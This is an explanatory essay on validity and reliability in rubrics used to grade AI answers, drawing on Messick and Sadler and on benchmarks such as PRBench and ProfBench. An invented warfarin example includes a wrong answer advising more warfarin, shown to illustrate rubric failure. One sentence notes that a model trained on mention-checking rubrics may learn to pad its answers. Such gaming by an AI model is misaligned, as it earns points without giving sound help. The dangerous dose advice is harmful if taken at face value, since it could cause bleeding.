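# Construct-irrelevant variance and checkable criteria in rubrics for AI outputs

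## What is a rubric score meant to measure, and how can it fail?

A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays and projects, and developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now use them to grade the models' answers. A grader marks each criterion as met or unmet, and a formula turns the marks into a single score. Researchers, developers and buyers then use that score to judge quality, concluding, for example, that one model gives sound medical advice or that another is weak on contract law.

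That last step can fail in two ways, both named long before language models existed. The psychologist Samuel Messick used the term "construct underrepresentation" for assessments that leave out important parts of the quality their users want to measure. He used "construct-irrelevant variance" for stable differences in scores that come from something other than that quality, as when answers score higher because they have neat headings.

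### Criteria, weights and marks

In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) define a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's output. They sort rubrics by how finely each rubric divides the judgment. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict, an analytic rubric gives separate scores for dimensions such as accuracy and clarity, and an atomic rubric consists of statements so small that the grader only answers yes or no to each. They treat the holistic kind as a forerunner of true rubrics.

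Rubrics are used to grade answers when no answer key exists. A program can compare a competition mathematics answer with the one right number, and it can run code against a set of tests, but it has nothing to compare an investment memo with. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants a restaurant in New York for a Tuesday night with a vegan friend. Many restaurants would be good answers, but each must be in New York, open on Tuesday nights and serve vegan food, so a grader can check those conditions instead of looking for one correct restaurant. The ProfBench test set, from the chip maker Nvidia, applies this idea to 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. A specialist spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, writing the question and some 15 to 60 criteria and then marking three models' answers.

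*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a set of 1,100 law and finance questions from the data company Scale AI, includes a question from a lawyer in New Hampshire. A police officer searched the client's house without a warrant, the client filmed the search, and the officer arrested him in his own driveway. The client now faces a felony wiretapping charge because the video has sound, and the lawyer wants the best defence before trial. The rubric for this question has more than twenty criteria. Five of them are shortened below, with marks for an invented answer.

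| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites *Glik v. Cunniffe* as the prevailing law in the federal First Circuit | +10 | met | 10 |
| Recommends dismissal under the free-speech protections of the New Hampshire Constitution | +8 | unmet | 0 |
| Infers that a driveway is often visible to the public | +7 | met | 7 |
| Suggests taking the arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion | +3 | met | 3 |
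| Mentions *State v. Gerring* | −5 | met | −5 |

The experts who wrote these rubrics chose whole-number weights between −10 and 10, leaving out 0. Weights of 8 and above go to points without which an answer fails, and weights of 1 to 3 go to optional extras. Negative weights go to faults, so a "met" there costs points. (The rubric classes *State v. Gerring* as "detrimental", a level that runs from −7 to −4. The −5 in the table is an assumption.)

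An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i I_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $I_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. The invented answer scores 10 + 7 + 3 − 5 = 15 out of a possible 28, or 0.54. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer with enough faults scores below 0. Akyürek and colleagues average $s$ over all questions to get a model's score, and set a negative average to 0.

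This formula can give the same answer different scores depending on how a criterion is worded. An author can write the last line of the table as a fault worth −5 or as a virtue, "does not mention *State v. Gerring*", worth +5. With the second wording, the invented answer gets 20 out of 33, or 0.61. Akyürek and colleagues therefore use a second version of the formula when they compare groups of criteria. It shifts the scale so that the worst possible answer gets exactly 0, and it gives 0.61 under either wording.

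A topic's weight also depends on how many criteria the rubric's author writes about it. In a plain weighted sum, ten small criteria about layout can together outweigh the one criterion about the conclusion, perhaps without anyone intending it. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on building financial spreadsheets, guards against this by having finance experts first set each category's share of the score, which is then divided among the criteria in that category. Its 129 criteria range in weight from 0.08% of the score for the correct file extension to 10.36% for the accuracy of the final calculation.

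Human specialists can mark answers against the rubric, as they did in ProfBench, where they gave a short reason for every yes or no. For routine use, a second language model, called a judge model, does the marking instead. The judge model in ProfBench receives the answer and a criterion but not the original question, because each criterion is meant to stand on its own. Wang and colleagues put the cost of a full run at $12 with one of OpenAI's models.

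### Reliability and agreement

A construct is the quality a score is meant to measure, such as the soundness of legal advice. Reliability is how consistent a score stays when someone repeats the grading, for instance with another grader. The usual evidence for reliability is inter-rater agreement, measured most simply as the percentage of marks on which two graders agree.

Percentages flatter graders when most marks fall on one side. Suppose two graders each go through 100 criteria and each mark 90 of them as met. Both say "met" on 85, both say "unmet" on 5, and they split on the other 10. They agree on 90%. But two graders who scattered 90 "met" marks at random would already agree on about 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

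$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that one would expect by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Had each grader marked only half of the criteria as met and still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

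In PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues asked two experts and three judge models to mark the answers of two AI systems on 101 tasks. Cohen's kappa was 0.589 between the two experts and ranged from 0.535 to 0.605 between judge models and experts. The team chose one of the judges with higher agreement as the grader because it was cheap to run. In ProfBench, annotators who marked 1,127 pairs of answer and criterion reached 0.912 on Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two graders. The two results come from different tasks and differently written criteria, so they can't be used to rank the two test sets. The PRBench figures support the modest claim that most of the judge models differ from an expert about as much as a second expert does.

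Agreement of this kind matters because nobody can draw a conclusion from marks that change with every grader. But Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, adopt the standard rule from educational testing that reliable marks are necessary but not sufficient for a valid interpretation.

### Validity belongs to the interpretation

Validity is the extent to which evidence and theory support how people interpret and use a score. Messick gives a similar definition in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). Validity therefore applies to the conclusions people draw from scores and, as Messick writes, "is not a property of the test or assessment as such".

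The evidence needed to justify a conclusion from a rubric score depends on the conclusion. When PRBench came out in November 2025, the best score on its legal questions was 0.50. The most cautious reading is that the model's answers earned, on average, half of the available weight after deductions for faults. This reading needs little support beyond accurate marking. To treat 0.50 as a measure of how well the model reasons about law, one also needs criteria that cover legal reasoning and weights that reflect what matters in it. A law firm that uses the score to justify letting the model write to clients unsupervised would also need to know how the scores relate to what happens to real clients.

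PRBench offers one piece of evidence on the second reading. Experts who had not written the tasks reviewed the criteria one by one and accepted 93.9% of them as accurate, well constructed and relevant. This figure does not measure agreement on marks. It supports the criteria that are in the rubrics, but a review of individual criteria gives little evidence about whether others are missing.

Messick had human test-takers in mind, but he uses "score" for any summary of regularities in performance, and he says a score can describe the quality of artistic products. His usage easily extends to scores for a language model's written answers.

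### Too narrow and too broad

An assessment underrepresents its construct when it is too narrow, leaving out part of what it is meant to measure. The New Hampshire rubric has criteria on intent because a wiretapping conviction there requires that the accused knowingly broke the statute. If the rubric's author had forgotten those criteria, a model that missed this defence entirely would have lost no points, and a reader who trusted the score could not have seen the gap from it.

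Construct-irrelevant variance makes an assessment too broad. Messick describes it as "excess reliable variance" that comes from other constructs or from the method of testing. Variance here means the spread of scores across answers, and "reliable" means that the spread recurs when the answers are graded again. A tired grader's occasional slips raise some scores and lower others, so they tend to cancel out over many answers. But a preference for headings favours the same answers each time, so a second round of grading produces the same gap as the first. If all graders share the preference, it can even raise the agreement between them.

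Messick distinguishes two kinds of construct-irrelevant variance. Construct-irrelevant difficulty lowers scores. For example, if a test of subject knowledge demands more reading skill than the subject does, poor readers and people with limited English will score below their actual knowledge. Construct-irrelevant easiness raises scores, as when the format of a question reveals the answer, some pupils already know the passage in a reading test, or a musician has already practised the piece used in a sight-reading exercise.

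If the construct is financial judgment, a single criterion can score some AI answers too low and others too high. One criterion in a PRBench finance rubric gives seven points to an answer that states at least five of seven assumptions about a bank's liquidity. Suppose that only four of them matter for a particular bank. An answer that identifies and explains those four gets no points on this criterion, while an answer that lists everything a treasury department might consider gets all seven points, even if it shows no grasp of which assumptions matter.

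According to Messick, both threats operate in every assessment. Aich and colleagues apply them to rubrics. Omissions underrepresent the intended content, while superfluous requirements and proxies (easily observed stand-ins for the real quality) add irrelevant variance.

### Who decides what is irrelevant?

Deciding what counts as irrelevant can be harder than the examples of file extensions and headings suggest. Messick calls the question "tricky and contentious", above all for complex performances, and gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas. An assessment of mathematical knowledge may well treat that skill as irrelevant, since a pupil who understands a proof but explains it badly should not lose marks for knowledge. But in 1989 the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics set out standards for what it called mathematical power, a broader construct that includes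 communication as well as knowledge. Differences in how well pupils communicate would therefore contaminate a score for knowledge but belong in a score for mathematical power. For Messick, the decision depends on how compelling the evidence and arguments are that the disputed skill is part of the construct.

*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), a study of how a language model scores written answers, treats spelling, vocabulary and sentence structure as relevant in a test of writing but irrelevant in a test of what the writer knows.

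Rubrics for professional advice contain many such borderline features. PRBench's legal criteria fall into eight categories, including legal accuracy, practical utility (next steps, checklists, references) and instruction following. A checklist for the client is part of the construct if the score is meant to measure how well a model serves a client, but irrelevant if it is meant to measure only how well the model reasons about law. The overall score mixes the two, which matters in practice. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro did remarkably well on instruction following but was not among the top four models overall. Someone interested only in legal reasoning is better off using the category scores.

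Whether something in a test is construct-irrelevant can also depend on the purpose of the score. Messick grants that if a job requires both reading and subject knowledge, an employer who only wants to predict job performance has no reason to worry about the test's reading demands. Those demands become a problem when the employer interprets the score as a measure of subject knowledge.

### Six kinds of evidence

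Since no single statistic can rule out both threats, Messick wants several kinds of evidence. He lists six aspects of validity and insists that they feed one overall judgment:

- Content: the tasks and criteria are relevant to the construct and represent its important parts.
- Substantive: a theory explains the performance, and evidence shows that those who take the test really use the processes it should call on.
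- Structural: the scoring rule fits the way the parts of the construct hang together.
- Generalizability: the meaning of the score holds across tasks, occasions, groups and graders.
- External: the score goes together with other measures of the same construct and stays distinct from measures of different ones.
- Consequential: someone has examined what follows from using the score, and has checked in particular that any harm does not stem from one of the two threats.

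PRBench and ProfBench both report agreement between graders, which addresses only a small part of the fourth aspect. The structural aspect gets less attention, even though it matters for any weighted sum, because success on some criteria makes up for failure on others. Messick noticed this in a mathematics placement test, where strength in some algebra skills could hide weakness in others. In MBABench-2.0, a spreadsheet that earned no credit for the final calculation but full credit for everything else would still score almost 90%. A spreadsheet with a wrong result would probably lose credit on other criteria too, but the weights alone do not ensure that.

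A rubric can fail by giving larger weights to less essential criteria. Aich and colleagues report this fault in 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts. They judged what was essential using simulated experts, five profiles that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 generated for each task. The finding therefore shows that the model's priorities differ from the human experts' in about a fifth of the rubrics, but not which priorities are right.

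### The rival view: validity as a fact about the test

Some theorists reject the idea that validity belongs to interpretations. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the outcomes of the measurement. A thermometer meets this definition because temperature exists and changes in it move the reading. *Validity and Truth*, by the same three authors, reduces the idea to the truth of one sentence, "Scores on test X measure attribute Y".

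The critics object that, on the older view, an interpretation can be valid even when there is nothing to measure. *The end of construct validity* gives the example of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning objects released. If validity depends on how well the evidence supports an interpretation, then readings of phlogiston "were valid" for a time and "became invalid" when the theory collapsed. The critics find this absurd, since phlogiston never existed. A follower of Messick can accept it, because Messick calls validity "an evolving property" and a judgment based on evidence should change when the evidence does. Much of the disagreement is about whether "validity" should mean the truth of a claim about a test or the strength of the case for it.

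Under the 2004 definition, a rubric's writers must say which attribute they mean to measure and show that it affects the score. The natural test is to add a legal error to a good answer, without changing its length or layout, and see whether the score drops. Under Messick's definition, this experiment is valuable evidence on one point, but a firm that wants to rely on the score for client work must still supply the rest of the argument for that use.

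The condition that the attribute exists is hard to meet when a rubric adds up different qualities. PRBench combines marks for legal accuracy, procedural correctness, practical utility and several other categories. There may be no single attribute underlying all those marks, and "quality of legal advice" may just be a name for the set of categories. If so, the total does not measure anything in the sense of Borsboom and colleagues, and we can ask about validity only for each category or criterion. On Messick's view, the total could still be defensible for a limited purpose, such as choosing between two models, if evidence supports that use.

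The causal definition does not rule out construct-irrelevant variance. As worded, it requires that the attribute influence the scores, but not that nothing else does. A rubric could satisfy both of the definition's conditions even if sound legal reasoning raised the score a little and tidy headings raised it a lot. To detect this, the experimenter also has to run the second half of the test, which is to change the headings, leave the law in the answer untouched, and see whether the score moves.

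## What is lost when an expert's criterion becomes a check for a mention?

Rubric authors can often replace a criterion that needs expert judgment with a list of things a good answer would mention, and give points for each one. Anyone can then grade the answer, but the points may no longer measure what the expert cared about.

In an invented example, a patient takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Her doctor then prescribes trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic, for a urinary infection, and she asks a chatbot whether she can take both.

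The combination is risky because the antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for an injectable brand of the antibiotic identifies sulfamethoxazole as an inhibitor of CYP2C9, an enzyme that breaks down warfarin. When the enzyme slows down, warfarin builds up and blood takes longer to clot. Doctors track this with the international normalized ratio (INR), a blood test whose result rises as clotting slows.

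Vega, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Warfarin and Antibiotics*, review studies of patients who took warfarin with an antibiotic. In one study of people aged 65 and over, the antibiotic was associated with 2.7 times the odds of a hospital stay for bleeding. In another, 31% of patients who received the antibiotic had an INR of 5 or more, above the usual target of 2 to 3. Malone, Horn and colleagues, in *Warfarin + Sulfamethoxazole-trimethoprim*, advise that patients may need more frequent INR tests and a change in their warfarin dose. Vega and colleagues suggest that doctors consider lowering the dose.

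### A perfect score for dangerous advice

Suppose a pharmacist's one criterion for the chatbot's answer is that it "recognises the danger and gives a safe plan". To apply this criterion, a grader has to know what the danger is and what would be safe. The rubric's author therefore replaces it with five checkable criteria worth ten points.

Two invented answers show the effect. Answer A reads: "This antibiotic makes your warfarin stronger, so you could bleed. Call your prescriber before you take the first tablet, and ask for an INR test a few days after you start. Don't change your warfarin dose on your own."

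Answer B fills a page, with neat headings and a disclaimer, and covers every point on the list. But it claims that the antibiotic weakens warfarin and advises the patient to take more warfarin until the antibiotic course is over.

| Checkable criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions an interaction | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mentions INR monitoring | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Lists signs of bleeding | 2 | 0 | 2 |
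| Advises contacting the prescriber | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses headings and a disclaimer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **10** | **7** | **10** |
| Added later: states correctly how the antibiotic changes warfarin's effect | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **New total** | **13** | **10** | **10** |

Answer A should have told the patient what bleeding looks like, but the pharmacist could fix that with one more sentence. With Answer B, she would have to stop the patient from following the advice.

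Adding a criterion for correctness worth three points, like the other important criteria, would leave both answers with 10 out of 13. Answer B's points for the bleeding signs, the headings and the disclaimer would make up for getting the pharmacology backwards.

A larger weight helps, but it has to be very large. If the new criterion is worth $w$ points, the two scores are

$$s_A = \frac{7 + w}{10 + w}, \qquad s_B = \frac{10}{10 + w}$$

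Answer A scores higher than Answer B once $w$ exceeds 3. But Answer B still scores above one half until $w$ reaches 10, the combined weight of all the other criteria. Few rubric authors would give one criterion that much weight, and Aich and colleagues found that experts sometimes give larger weights to less essential points.

In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), the education researcher D. Royce Sadler describes adding marks as fully compensatory, meaning that high marks on some criteria can offset low marks on others. He sees no sound theoretical reason for adding the marks and calls the rule a device of convenience.

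The summed score treats correctness as one merit among several, so it falls short on the structural aspect of validity in Messick's list. In the warfarin case, the value of much of the answer depends on whether it gets the direction of the effect right. That determines, for example, whether the advice about the dose is helpful or harmful.

Messick mentions an alternative, setting minimum requirements for the essential skills. Sadler describes a strict version, a conjunctive rule, under which work must reach a threshold on every criterion to earn a given grade. If the rubric made the correct direction a minimum requirement, Answer B would get nothing and Answer A would keep its 7 out of 10. Sadler suspects that experienced assessors often apply such rules by intuition, perhaps without being able to state them, and that this is one reason their overall judgment of a work differs from the sum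 of their marks.

The author could also keep the original five criteria and deduct ten points for advising a higher warfarin dose. That would bring Answer B down to zero as well, but only if the author had anticipated this error.

A plain sum also leaves out how criteria affect each other. Suppose Answer B told the patient to call her prescriber before taking any extra warfarin. The prescriber would probably catch the mistake. If it instead told her to raise the dose tonight and mention it at her next appointment, the prescriber might not catch it in time. Both versions advise contacting the prescriber, so both earn the point for that criterion. Sadler calls such combined effects interactions and counts 15 possible pairs among six criteria, and a rubric with twenty criteria has 190.

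Zou and Xu (2026) make a similar argument about creative writing in *Creative Quality Alignment*. They write that in a story, the characters' psychology shapes the plot and the plot constrains the tone, and that no choice of weights can recover the interactions a weighted sum leaves out. They trace the problem to an assumption that the dimensions of quality are conditionally independent, but a weighted sum needs only the weaker assumption that each criterion is worth the same number of points whatever the rest of the answer contains.

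An author can also write a criterion for a combination, such as "tells the patient to call before she changes any dose". Each such criterion covers only one interaction and is harder to mark than the smallest yes-or-no statements.

### Six qualities that the rewriting can drop

A check for a mention can measure less than the expert's wording did, even before anyone adds up the points. The table pairs expert and checkable wordings for six qualities of the warfarin advice. All the wordings are invented, and the last column gives the main threat to validity for each pair.

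| Quality lost | Expert's wording | Checkable wording | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the claim | Explains correctly how the antibiotic changes warfarin's effect | Mentions an interaction | Construct underrepresentation |
| Priority among points | Makes the bleeding risk the main message | Mentions the bleeding risk | Construct-irrelevant variance |
| Connected reasoning | Times the blood test to fit the way the interaction develops | Names CYP2C9 and mentions INR monitoring | Construct underrepresentation |
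| Fit to the case | Responds to the symptoms the patient reports | Lists signs of bleeding | Construct underrepresentation |
| Restraint | Recommends no more than the known facts support | Recommends a change in warfarin dose | Construct-irrelevant variance |
| Unforeseen valid approaches | Gives a safe plan | Mentions INR monitoring | Construct underrepresentation |

The checkable wording no longer tests whether the answer is true. Answer B meets it by mentioning an interaction, but fails the expert's criterion because it gets the direction wrong. Another antibiotic, rifampin, does weaken warfarin. Vega and colleagues cite a series of eight patients on rifampin whose warfarin dose had to rise by a median of 165%. The criteria "mentions an interaction" and "mentions INR monitoring" could apply to either antibiotic, so the score doesn't reflect whether an answer gets the direction right. The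 patient's safety depends on the direction because the two antibiotics call for opposite changes in warfarin dose.

A check for a mention loses the expert's sense of priority, because every mention counts the same wherever it appears in the answer. The FDA's label has a table of interactions with fifteen drugs or groups of drugs, and a chatbot could copy the whole table for a patient who takes only warfarin. The answer would mention the bleeding risk, along with almost anything else a rubric might ask for, but the patient could easily miss the one line that concerns her. Long lists therefore score well for a reason that has little to do with good advice, and a model trained against such a rubric may learn to pad its answers.

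An answer can also make two correct points without connecting them. Suppose it explains how sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9, then suggests an INR test at the patient's routine appointment in a month. It gets full marks on the checkable wording because it names the enzyme and mentions monitoring, but the test comes too late. In one study that Vega and colleagues describe, the odds of a hospital stay for gastrointestinal bleeding were highest six to ten days after patients started the antibiotic, at about 2.5 times the normal level. After 16 days the increase was no longer statistically clear. Someone who used the interaction to plan the monitoring would have scheduled the test for the first week or so, but the rubric doesn't check whether the plan follows from the interaction.

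Suppose the patient adds that her stools have been black since yesterday, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. An answer that advises her to watch for nosebleeds, bruises and black stools gets both points for listing signs of bleeding, even though it doesn't mention that she already has one of them and needs urgent care. Another answer might tell her to go to an emergency department at once and list no signs. The pharmacist would prefer that answer, but it gets no points on this criterion. The checkable wording gives points for general knowledge about bleeding but not for applying it to the person asking.

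A check for a mention can't easily reward restraint, which consists partly in what an answer leaves unsaid. An answer that tells the patient to halve her warfarin dose from tonight meets the criterion "recommends a change in warfarin dose", which seems well founded because Vega and colleagues suggest considering a lower dose. Answer A fails the criterion because it leaves the dose to the prescriber. But the chatbot doesn't know the patient's latest INR, and she may form a clot if she takes too little warfarin. Under this criterion, a model scores higher the more readily it recommends things, whether or not it has grounds for them.

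A good answer may also solve the problem in a way the rubric's author never considered. It might advise the patient to ask her prescriber, before the first tablet, whether a different antibiotic would work. This is sensible because, in a study of older patients on warfarin, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole was associated with 2.8 times the odds of bleeding in the upper digestive tract compared with amoxicillin or ampicillin. If the answer stops there, it scores 4 out of 10 (three points for the interaction and one for the prescriber). The pharmacist might still want an INR test, because infections and other antibiotics can also raise the INR, but she would hardly call the plan a failure. Messick warns against low scores that occur because an assessment lacks something relevant that would have let people show their competence, and this rubric has no points for suggesting a different antibiotic.

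### When do length, format and disclaimers count?

The warfarin rubric gives one point for headings and a disclaimer. Whether they deserve a point depends on the purpose of the answer and whether they help the reader.

The formatting of the FDA's label is useful. The label runs to many pages, but it opens with a summary under fixed headings, so a doctor can quickly find the short line on warfarin, which refers to the section with the details. If a score is meant to measure how well a reference document serves doctors, layout is part of the construct. In a three-sentence answer, headings would only get in the way, because the reader doesn't need help finding anything.

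Disclaimers vary in the same way. The label's summary begins with a notice that it does not contain everything doctors need for safe use and refers them to the full text, which a careful reader will then consult. A chatbot could similarly tell the patient that it doesn't know her latest INR and so can't tell whether her dose should change. This disclaimer is part of sound advice because it states a limit that matters to her decision. Answer B ends with the stock sentence "this is not medical advice", which does not correct the wrong dose. Under a criterion that only requires a disclaimer, both earn the same point.

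Length is rarely valuable in itself. A pharmacist checking a patient's six medicines may need a long answer to cover many interactions, while a worried patient on her phone may be safer with three sentences that she will read to the end. To separate length from content, a rubric author can imagine two answers with the same facts and advice, one twice as long as the other. Extra points for the longer answer are construct-irrelevant if experts who know the reader and the purpose would judge the two equally good. But if they would prefer the shorter one because the patient is more likely to follow it, brevity is part of the construct and deserves a criterion.

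The relation between content and presentation can be one-sided. Messick adds to his mathematics example that knowledge is not necessarily irrelevant to a score for communication. In medicine, a grader can ignore clear writing when scoring pharmacological knowledge, but can't ignore pharmacology when scoring communication with patients, because a clear explanation of a false claim still misinforms the patient.

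Sadler goes further when work barely addresses its task. He argues that presentation, technique and finish then cannot make up for the failure and are irrelevant to that judgment, and that giving credit for them misleads the student. On this view, headings may deserve a point in a safe answer and none in Answer B. A weighted sum that always gives a point for headings cannot make that distinction.

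### Can a list of criteria ever be complete?

Rubric authors can repair many of these losses with more specific checkable criteria, such as "states that the antibiotic strengthens warfarin", "recommends an INR test within the first week" and "tells the patient to get urgent care for the black stools". A grader can decide each of these from the answer and the criterion's wording alone. Authors can also check for some kinds of restraint with a criterion such as "does not tell the patient to change her warfarin dose without the prescriber". But they have to think of each fault or virtue beforehand, and Sadler argues that no author can think of them all.

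Sadler writes about university coursework, such as essays, designs and reports, that has no single correct response. Lecturers usually give students a list of criteria in advance, and he sees every such list as a sample from a larger pool. Published lists for written work commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but he once compiled more than 50 from such lists and could have added more. Some work will therefore have important features that the chosen criteria don't cover.

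While reading, an experienced marker may notice a feature that matters to the grade but isn't among the announced criteria. Sadler calls this an emergent criterion. If the marker ignores it, she gives a grade she believes is wrong, but if she counts it, she breaks an implied promise that only the announced criteria matter. Experts may also recognise some qualities from long experience without being able to put them into words, so those qualities never appear on a list.

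Sadler argues that a longer list does not solve the problem, because each division into smaller criteria makes it harder to combine the parts into a judgment of the whole. He calls the result indeterminacy, meaning that a fixed list and a rule for combining marks cannot, on their own, produce a fully valid grade for every piece of work.

Sadler proposes a strict test for whether a set of criteria covers enough. It has two parts:

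- Nobody can find or create a piece of work that is undoubtedly outstanding but does not excel on all the criteria.
- Nobody can find or create a piece of work that is clearly strong on all the criteria but is not of high quality.

The five-point warfarin rubric fails on both counts. If Answer A also listed the signs of bleeding, the pharmacist might call it excellent, yet it would score 9 out of 10 because it lacks headings and a disclaimer. Answer B gets full marks but is dangerous. One counterexample shows that a rubric is insufficient. Finding none is weaker evidence that the rubric is sufficient, because the search may not have been thorough enough. The test also needs someone who can recognise quality without the rubric.

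The argument is weaker for some rubrics for AI outputs than for the lists Sadler had in mind. His typical criteria are broad terms such as coherence or originality, which a lecturer applies to every essay. PRBench and ProfBench use a separate rubric for each question, so their criteria can specify in advance much more of what a good answer would contain. Sadler himself sets aside tasks where the criteria fully define quality, such as a technical solution that only has to work, run efficiently and handle difficult cases. The pharmacology in the warfarin example is nearly as settled, but how to turn it into advice for a particular patient is much more open.

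Zou and Xu reach Sadler's conclusion for creative writing, where unforeseen merits are probably most common. They argue that a rubric with a fixed set of dimensions will always underrepresent literary quality, and they report that their attempt to split literary judgment into a detailed tree of categories failed. This is one team's experience, and their experiments tested a way of training a model and did not compare rubrics with other grading methods.

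The evidence for Sadler's account is also limited. He developed his observations in conversations with academics, and he assumes that each piece of work has a "true" appraisal, which he admits begs the question. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examined 27 publications that criticise rubrics. They found that, with few exceptions, the evidence behind the criticisms was neither direct nor strong, and that several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience.

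This weakens claims about how often rubrics go wrong, but one example is still enough to show that a rubric can give a dangerous answer full marks. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, a summary for teachers, adds that the remaining criticisms largely disappear when teachers use rubrics to help students improve instead of to grade them. That does little to answer the criticisms for developers who rank models by rubric score, because ranking is a form of grading.

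A better defence of explicit criteria is that nobody can inspect or contest a standard that the assessor keeps private. Sadler sets out this case fairly. Published criteria let students see what a task requires and how the marker reached the grade, and they hold everyone to the same standard. Traditional holistic marking has a poor record by comparison. A mediocre essay can get a lower grade because it follows several excellent ones, and a marker's opinion of a student can affect the grade the work gets. Markers may also be biased by a student's race or gender, or become more lenient or severe as they go through a pile.

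The warfarin rubric supports this defence. Any pharmacist who reads it can object that it gives a point for headings and none for getting the direction right. If an anonymous doctor had scored Answer A at 4 out of 10 without explanation, nobody could tell whether the doctor had found an error or just disliked short answers.

Sadler replies that each mark on a separate criterion is still a judgment, so at least some of the same biases can affect it. He adds that explicit criteria may hide the real standard behind a "veil of rigour". Some lecturers form an overall impression and then adjust the marks on the criteria until the total matches it, so the student sees a careful calculation that did not produce the grade.

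Lecturers can adjust marks to fit their overall impression only because they see the whole work and all the marks together. The judge model in ProfBench marks an answer against one criterion at a time, so it cannot make such adjustments or report that an answer is dangerous when no criterion covers the danger.

Explicit criteria and expert judgment can be used together. Sadler wants assessors to judge the whole work first and then give their reasons. Other people can contest those reasons, but only after the judgment has been made, and the reasons may be rationalisations. A rubric can do something similar by keeping "gives a safe plan" next to the checkable criteria and asking the expert who marks it for a short explanation. If she marks it unmet for Answer B and writes "wrong direction, the patient could bleed", the model's developers can check her claim against the FDA's label.

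## Why can graders agree on a score that measures the wrong thing?

Two careful graders who mark the dangerous warfarin answer against the five-criterion rubric will both give it 10 out of 10. Neither has made a mistake, but their agreement shows only that they applied the criteria consistently.

Some simple algebra shows how far agreement and validity can come apart.

### Three reasons why scores differ

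Suppose several graders score the same large set of chatbot answers, and the construct is the soundness of the medical advice. Scores vary from answer to answer partly because some advice is sounder. They also vary because of features that have nothing to do with soundness but affect all graders alike, such as headings that earn a point. The rest is each grader's own error. The score that grader $g$ gives an answer is then

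$$X_g = T + I + E_g$$

where $T$ is the part that reflects the construct, $I$ is the irrelevant part that all graders share, and $E_g$ is the error of this one grader. If the three parts are uncorrelated and we rescale the scores so that their variance is 1, the variances of the parts are shares that add up to the whole:

$$t + i + e = 1$$

The reliability of a single grader is the correlation between the scores that two graders give to the same answers. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relation.) The two graders have $T$ and $I$ in common but not their errors, so

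$$\text{reliability} = t + i$$

The score's correlation with the construct depends on $T$ alone:

$$\text{correlation with the construct} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t \times 1}} = \sqrt{t}$$

The irrelevant share $i$ therefore adds as much to reliability as the construct share $t$ does, but adds nothing to the correlation with the construct. If reliability is 0.90, $t$ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.90, so the correlation can be anywhere from 0 to 0.95.

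This derivation assumes that the three parts are uncorrelated, that different graders' errors are independent, that every grader has the same shares, and that $T$ increases linearly with the construct. Real answers may well break the first assumption. If sounder answers also tend to have headings, headings are a proxy for soundness, and $\sqrt{t}$ understates the correlation. The second assumption fails when graders make the same mistakes, as two judge models can, because part of what looks like $e$ then belongs in $i$.

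The formulas apply to whole scores. Nobody can plug in the kappas from PRBench and ProfBench, which describe agreement on single yes-or-no marks.

### More graders remove only the error

The table compares a holistic rating with a checkable rubric, using shares invented for illustration. In this example, graders giving holistic ratings often disagree but respond mostly to soundness, while graders using the rubric rarely disagree but give many points for irrelevant features.

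| | Holistic rating | Checkable rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Construct share, $t$ | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Shared irrelevant share, $i$ | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Error share, $e$ | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Reliability, one grader | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with the construct, one grader | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Reliability, average of four graders | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with the construct, average of four graders | 0.86 | 0.66 |

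A developer who looked only at reliability would choose the rubric, although the holistic rating tracks soundness better. The rows for four graders follow from the fact that averaging $n$ independent graders divides the error variance by $n$ and leaves the other two parts as they were:

$$\text{reliability}_n = \frac{t+i}{t+i+e/n}, \qquad \text{correlation}_n = \sqrt{\frac{t}{t+i+e/n}}$$

The first formula is a form of the Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) gives the version for a test split into two equivalent halves, $2r/(1+r)$, where $r$ is the correlation between the halves. Here the halves are two holistic graders whose scores correlate at 0.65, so the average of their scores has a reliability of 1.30/1.65, or 0.79.

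Extra graders help the holistic rating a lot because much of its variance is error, which averaging reduces. With enough graders, its correlation with the construct approaches 0.92. The rubric has little of this error, and even a thousand graders could not raise its correlation above 0.67, because they would all give points for the same headings.

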